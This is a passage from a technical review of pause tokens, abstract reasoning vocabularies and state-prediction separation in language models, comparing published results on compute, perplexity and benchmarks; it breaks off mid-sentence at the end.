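Semformer's improvement on ordinary text must also have come mostly from better weights, because most of it remained without the tokens at inference. Yin and colleagues pretrained a model of 125 million parameters with 16 inserted tokens. On Wikitext, perplexity was 37.5 for a plain transformer, 35.9 with pause tokens, and 35.6 for Semformer with or without its tokens at inference. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word, perplexity was 42.5 for the plain transformer, 39.5 for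 Semformer without its tokens, and 38.8 with them. The model was very small, and Yin and colleagues note that larger ones still need testing.

Sometimes the plan is part of the output. In *Improving Pathfinding with Anchoring Tokens*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues have the model name a few intermediate nodes before it writes the path, which improves path-finding considerably. The content of these extra tokens clearly matters because they are part of the solution.

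### Reasoning in a reserved vocabulary

Wang and colleagues decided in advance what each planning token would mean. In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) let training determine the meanings. Their method, Abstract Chain-of-Thought, adds 64 tokens to the vocabulary. Before it answers, the model generates a sequence of up to 128 tokens drawn from these 64, in place of written reasoning. The software blocks all other tokens until that sequence ends.

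The new embeddings start out random, so the model first needs a reason to use them. Ramji and colleagues run three rounds of warm-up, each with two phases:

1. The model gets a problem, a written chain of thought, a sequence of abstract tokens and the answer. The abstract tokens can attend to the written reasoning but the answer can't, so anything useful in the reasoning has to reach the answer through the hidden states at the abstract tokens. The abstract tokens are random in the first round, and the model generates them in later rounds.
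2. The researchers remove the written reasoning. The model generates abstract tokens from the problem alone, then trains on those tokens together with the correct answer.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates several abstract sequences and answers for each prompt, another language model grades the answers, and training makes the attempts with higher grades more likely.

The table gives results for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 (accuracy on 500 MATH problems), AlpacaEval (how often a judge prefers the model's response) and HotpotQA (overlap with the correct answer to questions that require combining several facts). Token counts include the reasoning and the response.

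| Method | MATH-500 score | AlpacaEval score | HotpotQA score | MATH-500 tokens | AlpacaEval tokens | HotpotQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.4 | 52.4 | 51.1 | 1,205 | 322 | 527 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 46.7 | 49.0 | 142 | 212 | 173 |
| Written steps gradually removed in training | 88.6 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 169 | 245 | 136 |
| Written reasoning, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 92.6 | 58.4 | 58.1 | 1,671 | 496 | 735 |
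| Abstract tokens, warm-up only | 88.0 | 55.9 | 53.7 | 173 | 251 | 174 |
| Abstract tokens, warm-up and reinforcement learning | 90.8 | 60.8 | 58.8 | 144 | 225 | 171 |

On MATH-500, the model with abstract tokens came within two points of the one trained on written reasoning while generating 11.6 times fewer tokens. It scored slightly higher on the other two tests, with 2.2 and 4.3 times fewer tokens. Qwen3-32B showed similar results on MATH-500, scoring 94.6% with 167 abstract-model tokens, against 95.0% with 1,832 tokens for the written-reasoning model. All the Qwen3 models ran with their built-in thinking mode off, so the comparison is with fairly short written reasoning rather than the best these models can do.

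The savings shrink on harder problems. On AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, the 8B model scored 24.4% with abstract tokens and 25.6% with written reasoning, and the average output fell only from 9,343 tokens to 3,438. Since the abstract sequence can't exceed 128 tokens, over 3,000 of the remaining tokens must have been ordinary text in the response, where the model presumably did much of its reasoning.

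Ramji and colleagues also varied the size of the abstract vocabulary from 1 token to 512, a better test of specialization than Wang and colleagues' General condition. With a single token, the model goes through the same training and can still fill up to 128 positions, but it can vary only how many it fills, which conveys about 7 bits. With 64 tokens, each position can carry 6 bits, for up to 768 bits in a full sequence. On all three tests, scores rose as the vocabulary grew, then leveled off or declined slightly. On HotpotQA, the improvement was nearly linear up to 64 tokens. Since the limit on positions stayed the same, most of this improvement probably came from the choice among tokens.

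Shuffling the tokens also tests this, because it leaves the number of positions and the set of tokens unchanged. When the researchers shuffled each abstract sequence before the 8B model answered, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, close to the original model's accuracy. Shuffling the steps of written reasoning lowered accuracy by 11 points. So the order of the abstract tokens matters, but some of the drop may just reflect unfamiliar input, because 82.8% is below the 85.8% that the same model reached after fine-tuning to answer without a chain of thought.

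The 8B model also may not have needed the abstract tokens for most of its savings. The baseline that gradually removed written steps, without adding new vocabulary, scored 88.6% with 169 tokens, slightly better than abstract tokens after warm-up alone. Abstract tokens did better only after reinforcement learning, which that baseline didn't get. On the two smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Granite 4.0 Micro, abstract tokens scored about two points higher on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning, so they may help, but a fair comparison would give both methods the same training.

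### Tokens that can be turned back into text

People can't read an abstract sequence directly, and its tokens may not have meanings that can be put into words. Other researchers build the vocabulary by compressing written reasoning, which ties each token to some text. In *Token Assorted* (2025), an encoder turns a chain of thought of $L$ tokens into $L/r$ vectors and replaces each with the nearest entry in a learned codebook. That entry's index becomes a new token, and a decoder can turn the tokens back into text using the prompt. The language model then learns to reason in a mixture of these tokens and ordinary words. Ramji and colleagues argue that such codes tie the model to the reasoning they were made from, whereas reinforcement learning over tokens not tied to text could find other ways to reach the answer.

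*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) renders the written reasoning as an image, compresses the image with a network designed for reading text in images, and learns a codebook from the compressed output. A decoder that reads text keeps the codes recoverable. The codes become tokens in the language model's vocabulary, and the model learns to use them through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

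*OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also uses rendered reasoning for supervision, but compresses all of it into a single latent token. Outputs became 11 times shorter on average, and accuracy fell by 2.21% compared with written reasoning. On ProntoQA and ProsQA, two tests of long chains of logical deduction, the model scored 99.80% and 97.80%. One extra position adds almost no width, so extra parallel computation can't explain much of this performance. Either the token carries a useful summary of the reasoning, or training has taught the rest of the network to do without written steps. Removing the token from the trained model, or replacing it with the token from another problem, would help distinguish these explanations.

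## When do language models learn to use pause tokens?

Pause tokens did not help on the path-finding puzzle in the Semformer experiments, and Qwen3-8B scored lower on MATH-500 with them than without. Other researchers have found large gains. The results depend largely on whether pauses appear in a large amount of general training text or only in a small fine-tuning set, and on which predictions count toward the training loss. Pauses also add computation, and much of their advantage often disappears when an ordinary model is trained on enough extra text to use the same amount.

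### Pauses in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Goyal and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 130 million parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. Ordinary text has no marked boundary between a question and an answer, so there is no obvious place for a pause. They therefore inserted pauses at random positions, equal in number to 10% of the 2,048-token sequence, and trimmed the result back to 2,048 tokens. If $\tilde p_1,\dots,\tilde p_n$ is the sequence with its pauses, the model learns to minimize

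$$\sum_{k\notin S}-\log P(\tilde p_{k+1}\mid \tilde p_1,\dots,\tilde p_k)$$

where $S$ is the set of positions that come right before a pause. If two pauses stand between "cat" and "sat", for example, the loss skips the predictions at "cat" and at the first pause, and scores the prediction of "sat" at the second pause.

In fine-tuning, the boundary between question and answer is known, so the researchers appended 10 or 50 pause tokens to each question and applied the loss only to the answer. They appended the same number at inference.

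The table shows the 1-billion-parameter model's scores in percent for all four combinations of training with and without pauses. Each score is an average over five fine-tuning runs.

| Task | No pauses | Fine-tuning only, 10 pauses | Fine-tuning only, 50 pauses | Pretraining only | Both stages, 10 pauses | Both stages, 50 pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 36.4 | 36.6 | 40.2 | 38.4 | 51.7 | 55.9 |
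| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 29.9 | 30.7 | 30.3 | 31.1 | 31.3 | 31.6 |
| CommonSenseQA | 26.9 | 28.8 | 28.7 | 27.7 | 34.8 | 32.3 |
| PhysicalIQA (everyday physics) | 73.3 | 73.9 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 74.1 | 74.2 |
| GSM8K (math word problems) | 7.5 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 7.7 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 16.4 | 18.4 | 18.5 | 13.7 | 18.8 | 18.5 |
| Web Questions (facts) | 13.7 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 15.0 | 13.8 | 16.0 |
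| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 24.3 | 24.9 | 26.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the next sentence) | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.8 | 37.9 | 37.7 | 37.8 |

With pauses in both stages, the model improved on eight of the nine tasks. Goyal and colleagues put the gain on SQuAD at 18 points, though the scores in their table differ by 19.5. The gain was about 8 points on CommonSenseQA and 1 point on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 7.5% to 8.5%. For each task, their headline result is the better of the 10-pause and 50-pause scores. This inflates the gains somewhat but not the number of tasks improved, because either number of pauses alone also beats standard training on eight tasks. Some of those margins are tiny, such as 0.1 points on Web Questions with 10 pauses. The GSM8K gain is about the size of the variation between fine-tuning runs.

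Adding pauses only in fine-tuning raised scores on SQuAD by up to 4 points but lowered them on GSM8K and Web Questions. Goyal and colleagues suspect that standard pretraining biases a model toward finishing its computation quickly, so it makes poor use of the later positions.

The "pretraining only" column tests whether pause pretraining helps simply by producing better weights, since that model had no pauses in fine-tuning or inference. On SQuAD, it gained only 2 points, so nearly all of the 19.5-point gain required pauses at those later stages. On CoQA and PhysicalIQA, it got most of the gain, so better weights are the simpler explanation there. Goyal and colleagues repeated only the fine-tuning, so chance variation in a single pretraining run could have affected any of these comparisons.

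The smaller model improved on six of the nine tasks, but it did not show the larger model's gain on SQuAD. To explain why the extra computation did not help the smaller model more than the larger one, Goyal and colleagues conjecture that a small model has too few parameters to carry out many different computations at the added positions, which would fit their theorem about independent computations.

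The best number of pauses depended on the task. On GSM8K, 10 worked better than 50, while on SQuAD 50 worked better. A model fine-tuned with 10 pauses still beat the standard model when given only 5 at inference, but its accuracy dropped sharply when given none. This drop shows that the model had come to rely on the pauses, but it doesn't measure how much they add, because fine-tuning hadn't trained the model to answer without them.

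After pretraining with pauses, appending pauses to the question worked better than prepending them. The SQuAD score was 55.9% with appended pauses and 44.0% with prepended ones, though the two were nearly equal on CommonSenseQA. Prepended pauses could still help because Goyal and colleagues let the model attend in both directions within the question during fine-tuning, so those pauses could attend to the question, which a causal mask would have hidden from them. After standard pretraining, neither placement was consistently better.

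The two kinds of pretraining used the same amount of computation, because each processed 200 billion tokens. About 20 billion of the pause model's tokens were pauses, so it was trained on 10% less text. It used more computation in fine-tuning and inference. For a 100-token question, Goyal and colleagues calculate that ten pauses require as many extra floating-point operations (FLOPs) as adding two layers to the 24-layer model. They argue that two more layers could not have raised the SQuAD score by 18 points, which is plausible, but they didn't train such a model.

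### Letting the model answer before the last pause

Under a causal mask, a model's computation at each position can't depend on whether a pause comes next. When pauses are placed at random, the model therefore has to be able to predict the next word at every position, which may prevent it from using the first few positions to prepare a better prediction. Ordinary pause training also always uses the prediction from the last pause, even if an earlier prediction was better.

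Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Your Breath*, a paper mostly from Google DeepMind, gave the model a way to choose the position it answers from. Each text token gets up to $M$ steps, namely the token itself and $M-1$ pauses. At step $i$, the model assigns probability $d_i$ to a special "don't know" output, which postpones the answer. Let $t_i$ be the probability that it gives to the correct next token if it does answer. The chance of answering at step $i$ is then

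$$s_i=(1-d_i)\prod_{j<i}d_j,\qquad d_M=0$$

The last condition forces an answer at the final step. The loss for one text token is

$$\ell=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{M}s_i\,\gamma_i\,t_i$$

The factors $\gamma_i$ can make late answers worth less, but in the main experiments they all equal 1.

With one pause, there are two steps and the loss simplifies to

$$\ell=-\log\big[(1-d_1)\,t_1+d_1\,t_2\big]$$

Suppose the next word is hard to predict, and the model gives it a probability of 0.2 without a pause and 0.6 after one. With $d_1=0.5$, the sum is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4, for a loss of 0.92. Raising $d_1$ to 0.9 increases the sum to 0.56 and lowers the loss to 0.58.

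Now suppose that waiting makes the prediction worse, from 0.9 to 0.7. Ordinary pause training scores only the second step, so its loss is −log 0.7 = 0.36. With $d_1=0.1$, the new loss is −log 0.88 = 0.13. The derivative shows how the model learns to choose:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial d_1}=-\frac{t_2-t_1}{(1-d_1)\,t_1+d_1\,t_2}$$

Gradient descent raises the probability of "don't know" when the second prediction is better and lowers it when the first is better. Training doesn't require labels for hard words, and the model can't do well by outputting "don't know" forever.

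They fine-tuned two of Google's Gemma models on C4 text. The table shows perplexity on held-out text (lower is better). The second row is a baseline with as many positions as the three-pause models, but with text in every position.

| Training | Gemma3-4B | Gemma1-2B |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 10.670 | 12.173 |
| No pauses, four times as much text | 10.694 | 11.953 |
| Ordinary pause training, 1 pause | 10.512 | 12.098 |
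| Ordinary pause training, 3 pauses | 10.359 | 11.983 |
| Catch Your Breath, 1 pause | 10.351 | 11.865 |
| Catch Your Breath, 3 pauses | 10.131 | 11.657 |

One pause with the new loss worked at least as well as three with the old loss. The 4B results varied by no more than 0.005 across three runs with different data orders, so chance can't explain the differences.

The comparison at equal computation is less clear. For Gemma1-2B, training on four times as much text worked slightly better than ordinary pauses but worse than the new loss. For Gemma3-4B, training on four times as much text made the model slightly worse than the baseline, which is suspicious. The researchers had chosen the learning rate on the 2B model, so it may not have suited this run, and the 4B comparison may overstate the benefit of pauses. When they pretrained a Gemma1-2B from scratch, perplexity fell from 12.893 without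 pauses to 12.500 with ordinary pauses and 12.054 with the new loss, but they report no baseline with more text for that experiment.

It's also not certain why the new loss works better. In the main experiments, every text token had the same number of pauses, so uncertainty about whether a pause was coming can't explain the improvement. The remaining difference is that the new loss can use the predictions from all four steps, so part of its perplexity gain might come from averaging them. Still, the model learned something about when waiting helps. The Spearman correlation between the "don't know" probability and the improvement at the next step was 0.38 at the first step, 0.16 at the second and 0.27 at the third. The model stopped early after fragments such as "didn", whose continuation is obvious, and later after plural nouns such as "players". Forcing it to stop at random steps made performance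 much worse.

The new loss had only a small advantage over ordinary pauses on benchmarks, where the software always took the most probable output instead of averaging. Gemma3-4B scored 49.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without pauses, 52.7% with ordinary pauses and 54.0% with the new loss. On GSM8K, after further fine-tuning on its training problems, the corresponding scores were 47.6%, 53.2% and 53.9%. HellaSwag scores rose from 24.7% to 27.9%, but guessing among its four options gives 25%, so that result doesn't mean much.

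These gains came from fine-tuning alone, which had mostly failed for Goyal and colleagues. Galashov and colleagues suggest three reasons. They gave the first, second and third pause separate identities, so the model could easily use them for different computations. They also gave all pauses in a row the same position number, and they inserted pauses after every text token instead of rarely and at random. The amount of training may matter as well. Their fine-tuning was closer to continued pretraining, since it used about 13 billion tokens of general text (6.4 million sequences of 2,048 text tokens), whereas GSM8K contains only 8,500 problems.

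The "don't know" output doesn't save computation in this version, because the software inserts all three pauses after every token whether or not the model uses them. This quadruples the context length and the size of the KV cache.

### Moving the prediction to a second stream

A pause after every token also lets a model separate two uses of the hidden state. Normally, the model uses the same hidden state to predict the next token and to compute keys and values that all later positions can attend to. During training, the gradient at position $i$ therefore comes partly from the loss at $i$ and partly from the losses at later positions. According to *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026), these two uses compete, and a model that handles them separately should predict better.

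To test this, they inserted a learned token after every text token and predicted the next text token from the added token's position. The text tokens' keys and values stay in the cache, but those of the added tokens expire after 64 positions. Although both kinds of position use the same weights, the text positions can then specialize in storing information ("state") and the added positions in predicting.

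The experiments used models of five sizes, from 53 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens. Separation lowered the loss by 0.042 nats at the smallest size and 0.068 at the largest. A nat is the unit of cross-entropy loss with natural logarithms, and a drop of 0.01 nats lowers perplexity by about 1%. Average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 2 to 3 points.

This design both separates the two jobs and adds computation, so Monea and colleagues also trained a control called Delayed State. It has the same number of added positions and the same computation, but each added position does both jobs. At the largest size, the loss was 2.458 for the standard model, 2.410 for Delayed State and 2.390 for the separated model. The extra computation alone therefore produced about 70% of the gain, and separating the jobs produced the rest. At the smallest size, the extra computation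 produced half. Another control permanently kept the keys and values of all the added tokens, which nearly doubled peak memory, but it did worse than the separated model at every size.

Langford, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *Almost Free State Prediction Separation*, went further with what they call a free pause. It takes up no position in the sequence:

1. The state stream is an ordinary transformer pass over the text, which writes keys and values at every layer.
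2. The prediction stream starts from one learned vector, the same at every position. At each layer it forms only a query, which attends to the state stream's keys and values up to that position, and then goes through the feedforward network.
3. The model predicts the next token from the prediction stream, and training applies the loss only there.

The prediction stream writes no keys or values, so a prediction can't attend to earlier predictions, and the KV cache doesn't grow. Because the two streams share all their weights, the model has only one more vector than a standard transformer. Researchers can therefore turn on the free pause partway through an ordinary training run.

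At inference, the model runs only the state stream over the prompt, except at the last position, where prediction begins. From there, it runs both streams together for each generated token. This nearly doubles the arithmetic, but generation usually spends most of its time reading weights and cached keys and values from memory, and the two streams can share those reads. In a small benchmark on an Nvidia B200, a generation step took only about 1% longer. The overhead would presumably be larger on a server handling enough simultaneous requests to make arithmetic the bottleneck.

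Liu, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Decode-Branch Transformers*, developed a similar design at about the same time. Their second stream also reads the cache without writing to it, but it starts from a separate embedding of the current token and receives information directly from the first stream at each layer. The final prediction mixes both streams' probabilities, with at least half the weight on the first stream:

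$$P=\alpha\,p+(1-\alpha)\,q,\qquad \alpha=\max\Big(\tfrac12,\ \sum_v p(v)^2\Big)$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are the first and second streams' distributions over the vocabulary. When the first stream is confident, the sum is large and the second stream gets less weight. In ablations, this mixture predicted better than the second stream alone, which makes it more plausible that averaging also contributes to the gains from Catch Your Breath.

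### Pauses or more text?

In their main experiment, Langford and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The free pause lowered the loss from 2.8957 to 2.8673, a drop of 0.0284 nats on the same text. But the second stream repeats most of the computation, so training took about 1.9 times as many FLOPs as it would for a standard model. With that much compute, a standard model could have been trained on 190 billion tokens.

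The standard model's loss fell from 2.8957 at 100 billion tokens to 2.8742 at 150 billion, or about 0.037 nats per doubling of the text. At that rate, its expected loss after 190 billion tokens, which is 0.93 doublings from 100 billion, is 2.8957 − 0.93 × 0.037 = 2.861. This is 0.006 nats lower than the loss of the model with the free pause, so the pause model's advantage at equal tokens becomes a small disadvantage at equal FLOPs.

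Starting the free pause later changes the result. In the table, negative numbers favor the free pause:

| Free pause starts | Loss after 100 billion tokens | Difference at equal tokens | Difference at equal machine time | Difference at equal FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the beginning | 2.8673 | −0.028 | −0.005 | +0.006 |
| After 42.5% of training | 2.8691 | −0.027 | −0.012 | −0.005 |
| After 75% of training | 2.8756 | −0.020 | −0.013 | −0.009 |

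The comparison is more favorable in machine time than in FLOPs because the two-stream model makes better use of the processors, so 1.9 times the FLOPs takes only 1.57 times as long. Starting late works better because the model learns to use the second stream quickly. Most of the benefit appears within about 15 billion tokens, and running two streams earlier mostly wastes computation. This also helps explain the earlier fine-tuning results, since a model apparently needs billions of tokens of training with pauses but doesn't need them throughout pretraining.

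An advantage of 0.009 nats is modest, equivalent to about 18% more training text at 0.037 nats per doubling. The evidence for it comes from one model size, mostly single runs, and an estimate of how the standard model would have improved with more text. On a combined score for 21 benchmark tasks, the model with the free pause from the beginning scored 0.347, while the standard model scored 0.327 on the same text and 0.348 with 50% more text. The model with the late start scored 0.348 with only 14% more machine time, but the measurement error of about 0.01 is too large to rank the three best models.

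Monea and colleagues made a broader comparison, in which the standard model could spend its budget on more parameters as well as more text. At each budget, they compared the best standard model with the best separated one:

| Training FLOPs | Best standard model's loss | Best separated model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 2.934 | 2.979 |
| 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.806 | 2.825 |
| 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.674 | 2.677 |
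| 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.598 | 2.593 |

Standard models were better at small budgets, but their lead shrank, and models with separation overtook them at about 2.1 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly the compute needed to train the 1.7-billion-parameter standard model on 15 billion tokens. At the largest budget, separation led by 0.020 nats. If this trend continued, it would be a strong argument for a second stream in large models. But the full free-pause run by Langford and colleagues used more compute than any of these runs and still fell slightly behind at equal FLOPs. That run used a different design, data and optimizer, so the crossover point probably depends on more than the budget.

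The training-compute comparison by Liu and colleagues favors a second stream. A small 12-layer model with two streams reached a lower loss on 20 billion tokens than the standard model did on 40 billion. By then, the standard model was approaching the limit of what it could learn from more text. In the curves they fitted to the results, the loss levels off at 2.942 for the standard model and 2.901 with two streams. A second stream is a better use of compute when a model of fixed size has already seen so much text that more would add little.

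Adding pauses throughout pretraining works about as well as using the same computation to train on more text, and which works better depends on the setup. A second stream that starts late seems slightly better than more text. Pauses look much better when computation is plentiful but good text is scarce. At 1.7 billion parameters, before the final learning rate decay, Monea and colleagues' separated model matched a standard model trained on 2.6 times as many tokens.

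Adding layers is another alternative, besides training on more text. Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, trained a 12-layer separated model and a 24-layer standard transformer that used almost the same computation per token. On the same 20 billion tokens, the standard model had a lower loss, 2.756 compared with 2.797 for the separated model. However, it needs more memory, because doubling the layers also doubled the parameters outside the vocabulary tables.

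Kim then separated the two jobs without adding computation, in a model called Sequential. It has six layers that only store information and six that only predict, each with its own weights, and every prediction layer reads the output of the last storage layer. It has the same number of non-embedding parameters and uses the same number of FLOPs as a standard 12-layer transformer. Its loss was 2.801, compared with 2.865 for the standard transformer, which is 93% of the gain from Monea and colleagues' method. A version that starts each prediction from a single learned vector, like the free pause, reached 2.805.

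In Monea and colleagues' experiments, extra computation without separation had also produced much of the gain. The benefits of extra computation and separation therefore seem to overlap, and either change alone can produce much of the improvement. When Kim trained Sequential for longer, to match the total FLOPs of the separated model with shared weights, Sequential scored better at both sizes tested, with 2.760 against 2.797 at 92 million non-embedding parameters and 2.557 against 2.583 at 327 million.

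Sequential's advantage over the standard transformer shrank from 0.064 to 0.042 nats between those two sizes, so it might disappear in much larger models. The smaller Sequential model was also worse at retrieving information from far back in its input. After additional training on long texts, it retrieved a hidden passkey from 16,000-token inputs 36% of the time, compared with 55% for the standard transformer, even though it predicted ordinary text better at that length.

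## Where should pause tokens go during fine-tuning?

Most developers start from a model pretrained without pauses and fine-tune it on far less text than the billions of tokens in the experiments above. In this setting the position of the pauses matters, and the end of a sentence or reasoning step has the best support. Masked pauses there improved average math scores in all six models that one group tested, though sometimes by less than a point. Those models answer without pauses after training, so the gain can't come from extra computation at inference.

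### How each method chooses its positions

Goyal and colleagues put pauses between the prompt and the answer and kept them there at inference. The other placements are inside the answer, which the model writes itself at inference, so it has to either generate the pauses or do without them.

*Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) uses the model's own probabilities to decide where pauses go. Its method, Dynamic Inserting Tokens Training (DIT), computes the model's probability for every token in the reference answer, inserts one pause before each of the five least likely tokens, and trains the model on the result. In one GSM8K example, one pause falls in the middle of the name "Janet" and two others at the ends of sentences. At inference, the model answers without pauses because there is no reference answer to score and it hasn't learned to generate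 them.

*Think in Sentences* (Liu, Li and Xu, 2026) puts a new token at the end of every sentence, in both the prompt and the answer. The model is trained to predict this token, so after fine-tuning it generates one after each sentence it writes.

*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also places pauses at boundaries, but masks the loss. Its method, Masked Boundary Pause, finds the ends of reasoning steps with fixed rules based mainly on line breaks, and treats each line of code as a step. It adds about 16 pauses to an average math answer and 27 to an average program.

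| Placement | Position of the pauses | Prediction target? | Present at inference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the prompt | Between question and answer | No | Yes |
| Random | Anywhere in the answer | No | No |
| Low likelihood (DIT) | Before the least likely answer tokens | No | No |
| Sentence boundary (Liu, Li and Xu) | After each sentence of prompt and answer | Yes | Yes |
| Masked Boundary Pause | After each step or code line of the answer | No | No |

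### The comparison, with and without 40 questions

Jaehyeon Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with each placement, using the same number of pauses. They trained one set of models on about 83,000 math problems and another on 100,000 coding problems. The math average covers GSM8K, MATH, MATH-500, the competition problems of AMC23, and Minerva, a set of undergraduate science questions. The code average covers HumanEval, MBPP and a stricter version of each. All scores are percentages:

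| Training | Math average | Math average without AMC23 | Code average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 48.0 | 60.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 51.4 | 57.3 | 65.2 |
| Pauses after the prompt | 50.5 | 55.7 | 66.6 |
| Random pauses | 49.7 | 57.1 | 65.3 |
| Low-likelihood pauses | 46.4 | 50.5 | 66.9 |
| Boundary pauses, masked | 53.9 | 57.9 | 67.7 |
| Boundary pauses, not masked | 51.3 | 57.2 | 64.9 |

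Masked boundary pauses rank first in every column, but most of their lead in math comes from AMC23, which has only 40 questions. The model with boundary pauses solved 15 of them and the ordinary model solved 11. That difference of four accounts for 2.0 of the 2.5 points between the two averages, and without AMC23 the gain is 0.6 points. Excluding AMC23 also shrinks the apparent benefit of masking from 2.6 points to 0.7.

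A difference of four questions is well within the range of chance. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that a model's score on AMC23 could vary by up to 13 points when only the random seed for sampling answers changed. Jaehyeon Kim and colleagues removed that source of noise by always taking the most probable token, but training is also random, and they report one score per setting. Their main results show boundary pauses gaining 0.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning on GSM8K and 1.6 on MATH, while a second comparison on the same base model shows gains of 2.1 and 2.0. A difference of 0.6 points in one model therefore means little.

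The other models give boundary pauses more support. This table leaves out AMC23 and shows the change in the math average relative to ordinary fine-tuning, calculated from the paper's full results:

| Model | After the prompt | Random | Low likelihood | Masked boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | −1.7 | −0.2 | −6.9 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.8 | +0.1 | −4.6 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.4 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +1.5 |
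| Llama 3.2 1B | −2.7 | +0.5 | −6.1 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −1.5 | −0.3 | −7.2 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.0 | −0.1 | −6.2 | +2.9 |

Boundary pauses helped all six models, by 2.0 points on average, while random pauses made almost no difference except in Qwen3-8B. If boundary pauses had no effect, the chance of all six models improving would be 1 in 64. In Qwen3-8B, every placement helped, and low-likelihood pauses helped most. That model was trained with LoRA at a tenth of the learning rate used for the 8B Llama, so its weights may not have changed much.

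The evidence from code is weaker. Boundary pauses beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.5, 1.5 and 0.6 points in the three Qwen models, but random pauses did slightly better than boundary pauses in the 4B model. The 8B Llama gained 0.4 points, but its learning rate of 10⁻⁸ was so low that training can hardly have changed the model.

The comparison may also be unfair to pauses after the prompt. The paper doesn't specify whether those pauses stayed in place at inference, and a model trained with them could do worse without them. Liu, Li and Xu did keep ten such pauses at inference when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions, and got a different result:

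| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pauses after the prompt | Sentence-boundary tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 72.5 | 75.4 | 74.9 |
| MATH | 30.9 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 48.5 | 56.0 | 54.3 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 56.1 | 60.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 34.3 | 35.7 | 40.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.9 | 24.2 | 27.4 |

Here, pauses after the prompt were best for math and reading, while sentence-boundary tokens improved every test score. The boundary tokens also have to be in the prompt. When they were left out, the same model's GSM8K score fell to 71.4%, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

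Liu, Li and Xu tested random placement only in a version without training, in which worked examples in the prompt show the model where to write the boundary token. Placing the boundary token this way raised Qwen2-7B's score on GSM8K from 73.9% to 81.7%. The same number of tokens at random positions improved the score much less, so the position itself seems to matter.

### Why did low-likelihood pauses do so badly?

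In their own experiments, Kim, Kim and Thorne found that low-likelihood pauses usually helped. Each cell shows the score after ordinary fine-tuning, then the score with DIT:

| Model | GSM8K | AQUA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 51.6 → 56.3 | 40.2 → 43.4 | 14.0 → 17.4 |
| Phi-3 Mini (3.8B) | 78.8 → 78.6 | 62.5 → 62.8 | 32.2 → 32.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 65.0 → 66.9 | 70.7 → 70.0 | 12.6 → 14.0 |

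Most of the improvement is in Phi-2. The average gain across the six results for the other two models is only 0.4 points. That is still better than the result for Qwen3-1.7B, where low-likelihood pauses lowered GSM8K accuracy from 82.4% to 68.0%.

The two setups differ in base models, training data and number of pauses. Kim, Kim and Thorne trained on one dataset at a time, with 5,610 examples for GSM8K and five pauses per answer. The later comparison used a mixture about 15 times as large, with an average of 16 pauses per answer.

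The number of pauses could matter because of a mismatch between training and inference. When a pause always comes before a hard token, the model practices predicting that token only from the pause, but at inference it has to predict the token from an ordinary word. With 16 pauses, this affects the 16 hardest tokens in each answer. Boundary pauses create the same mismatch for the first token of each step, but that token is often a routine word such as "So". This explanation is untested, and DIT's result on Phi-2 counts against it, since there was no consistent trend between one pause and ten.

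The reasoning behind DIT is also open to doubt. Kim, Kim and Thorne argue that a pause raises the loss on the next token, so training concentrates on the tokens that are hardest for the model to predict. But a token can be unlikely because many continuations would be equally good, and Galashov and colleagues point out that DIT can't distinguish this from uncertainty that the model could resolve. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) took nearly the opposite approach, masking tokens to favor those to which the model already assigned high probability. This reduced forgetting and improved performance on the target task.

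In an early experiment by Kim, Kim and Thorne, pauses worked better at sentence ends than before unlikely tokens. Phi-2, trained on GSM8K with pauses as prediction targets, scored 53.8% with the first placement, 47.2% with the second and 52.1% without pauses. The number of pauses also differed, with ten at each sentence end but only five in total before unlikely tokens. Masking the loss on pauses raised the score for the second placement to 56.3%, but they report no masked result for the first.

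### Do pauses change what training overwrites?

Models trained with Masked Boundary Pause run without pauses, so their advantage must lie in the weights. Jaehyeon Kim and colleagues propose that masked pauses make fine-tuning overwrite less of what the model learned in pretraining. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss trains the last position of each step to predict the first token of the next step. With a masked pause between the steps, the pause position makes that prediction instead. The loss then affects the last position of the step only indirectly, through later positions that attend to it, so fine-tuning should preserve more of the model's pretrained behavior there.

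Their first pilot used a two-layer transformer and sequences of numbers that follow the rule

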